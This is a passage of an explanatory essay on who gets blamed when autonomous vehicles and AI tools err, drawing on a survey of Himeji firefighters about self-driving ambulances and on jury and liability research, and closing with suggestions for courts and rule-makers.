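Most participants in these experiments were members of the public. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan. Respondents imagined a future self-driving ambulance whose crew did not need to touch the steering wheel or pedals, then named the party most responsible if it crashed.

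| Most responsible party | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 (61.8%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 (23.5%) | 9 (26.5%) |
| Fire department | 5 (14.7%) | 6 (17.6%) |

Most respondents chose the crew, who were not driving and might have been treating a patient. The 18 who chose the crew in both conditions gave them about 85% of the total responsibility on average. Respondents trusted the ambulance less and felt more anxious when they imagined an emergency, but 30 of the 34 named the same responsible party in both conditions.

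The survey is too small to show what firefighters in general believe. Even if the 34 respondents had been a random sample, the true figure for ordinary driving could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 76%. Only one of them had used a highly automated driving service.

The questions also left out how the crash happened and whether the crew could have intervened. Some respondents may have pictured a crew member supervising the driving, in which case choosing the crew was reasonable. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi suggest that ideas about professional duty may have shaped the answers. One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if drivers might be held responsible for crashes while the system was in control.

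### What courts and rule-makers can use

Chockler and Halpern's measure can help a court set out who could have changed the outcome and what else would have had to change. It does not establish a legal duty, even when a party's degree of responsibility is high. In Texas, more generation would have reduced the need for power cuts, but an appeals court held that the generators owed homes and businesses no duty to supply them with power.

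Experiments predict jurors' reactions better than they show what a defendant deserves. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2015) argue that the state should blame someone for failing to prevent a crash only if it could realistically expect that person to foresee the danger and act. If many participants blame a driver who had no time to react, a court has reason to warn jurors about that tendency, but not to adopt it as a standard.

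Awad and colleagues fear that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when human and machine both err, and suggest that national safety rules may be needed instead. The 2.6-point gap in their representative sample is weak support for so broad a conclusion. Their participants also judged invented stories, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or debating with other jurors. There are stronger arguments for national rules, such as the regulator's better access to a company's test data.

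Expected blame can still change behaviour before any case reaches court. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability is likely to influence doctors who decide whether to follow AI advice, hospitals that adopt the tools and developers who make them. Awad and colleagues worry that drivers may avoid correcting a machine's mistake so that the blame stays with the machine.

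Working procedures may also affect blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors' views of a radiologist's liability depended on how AI fitted into the radiologist's work. A transport agency could apply this finding by giving operators a set routine for checking the software's advice, as long as it leaves them time to think.

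Rule-makers can also decide in advance who pays, as California did by placing its penalties for blocked emergency work on the company. Where individuals can still be blamed, rule-makers could require incident reports to state when the person learned of the danger, what the display showed and how many seconds they had to act. Jurors would then have to consider both whether an override existed and whether the person could have used it.
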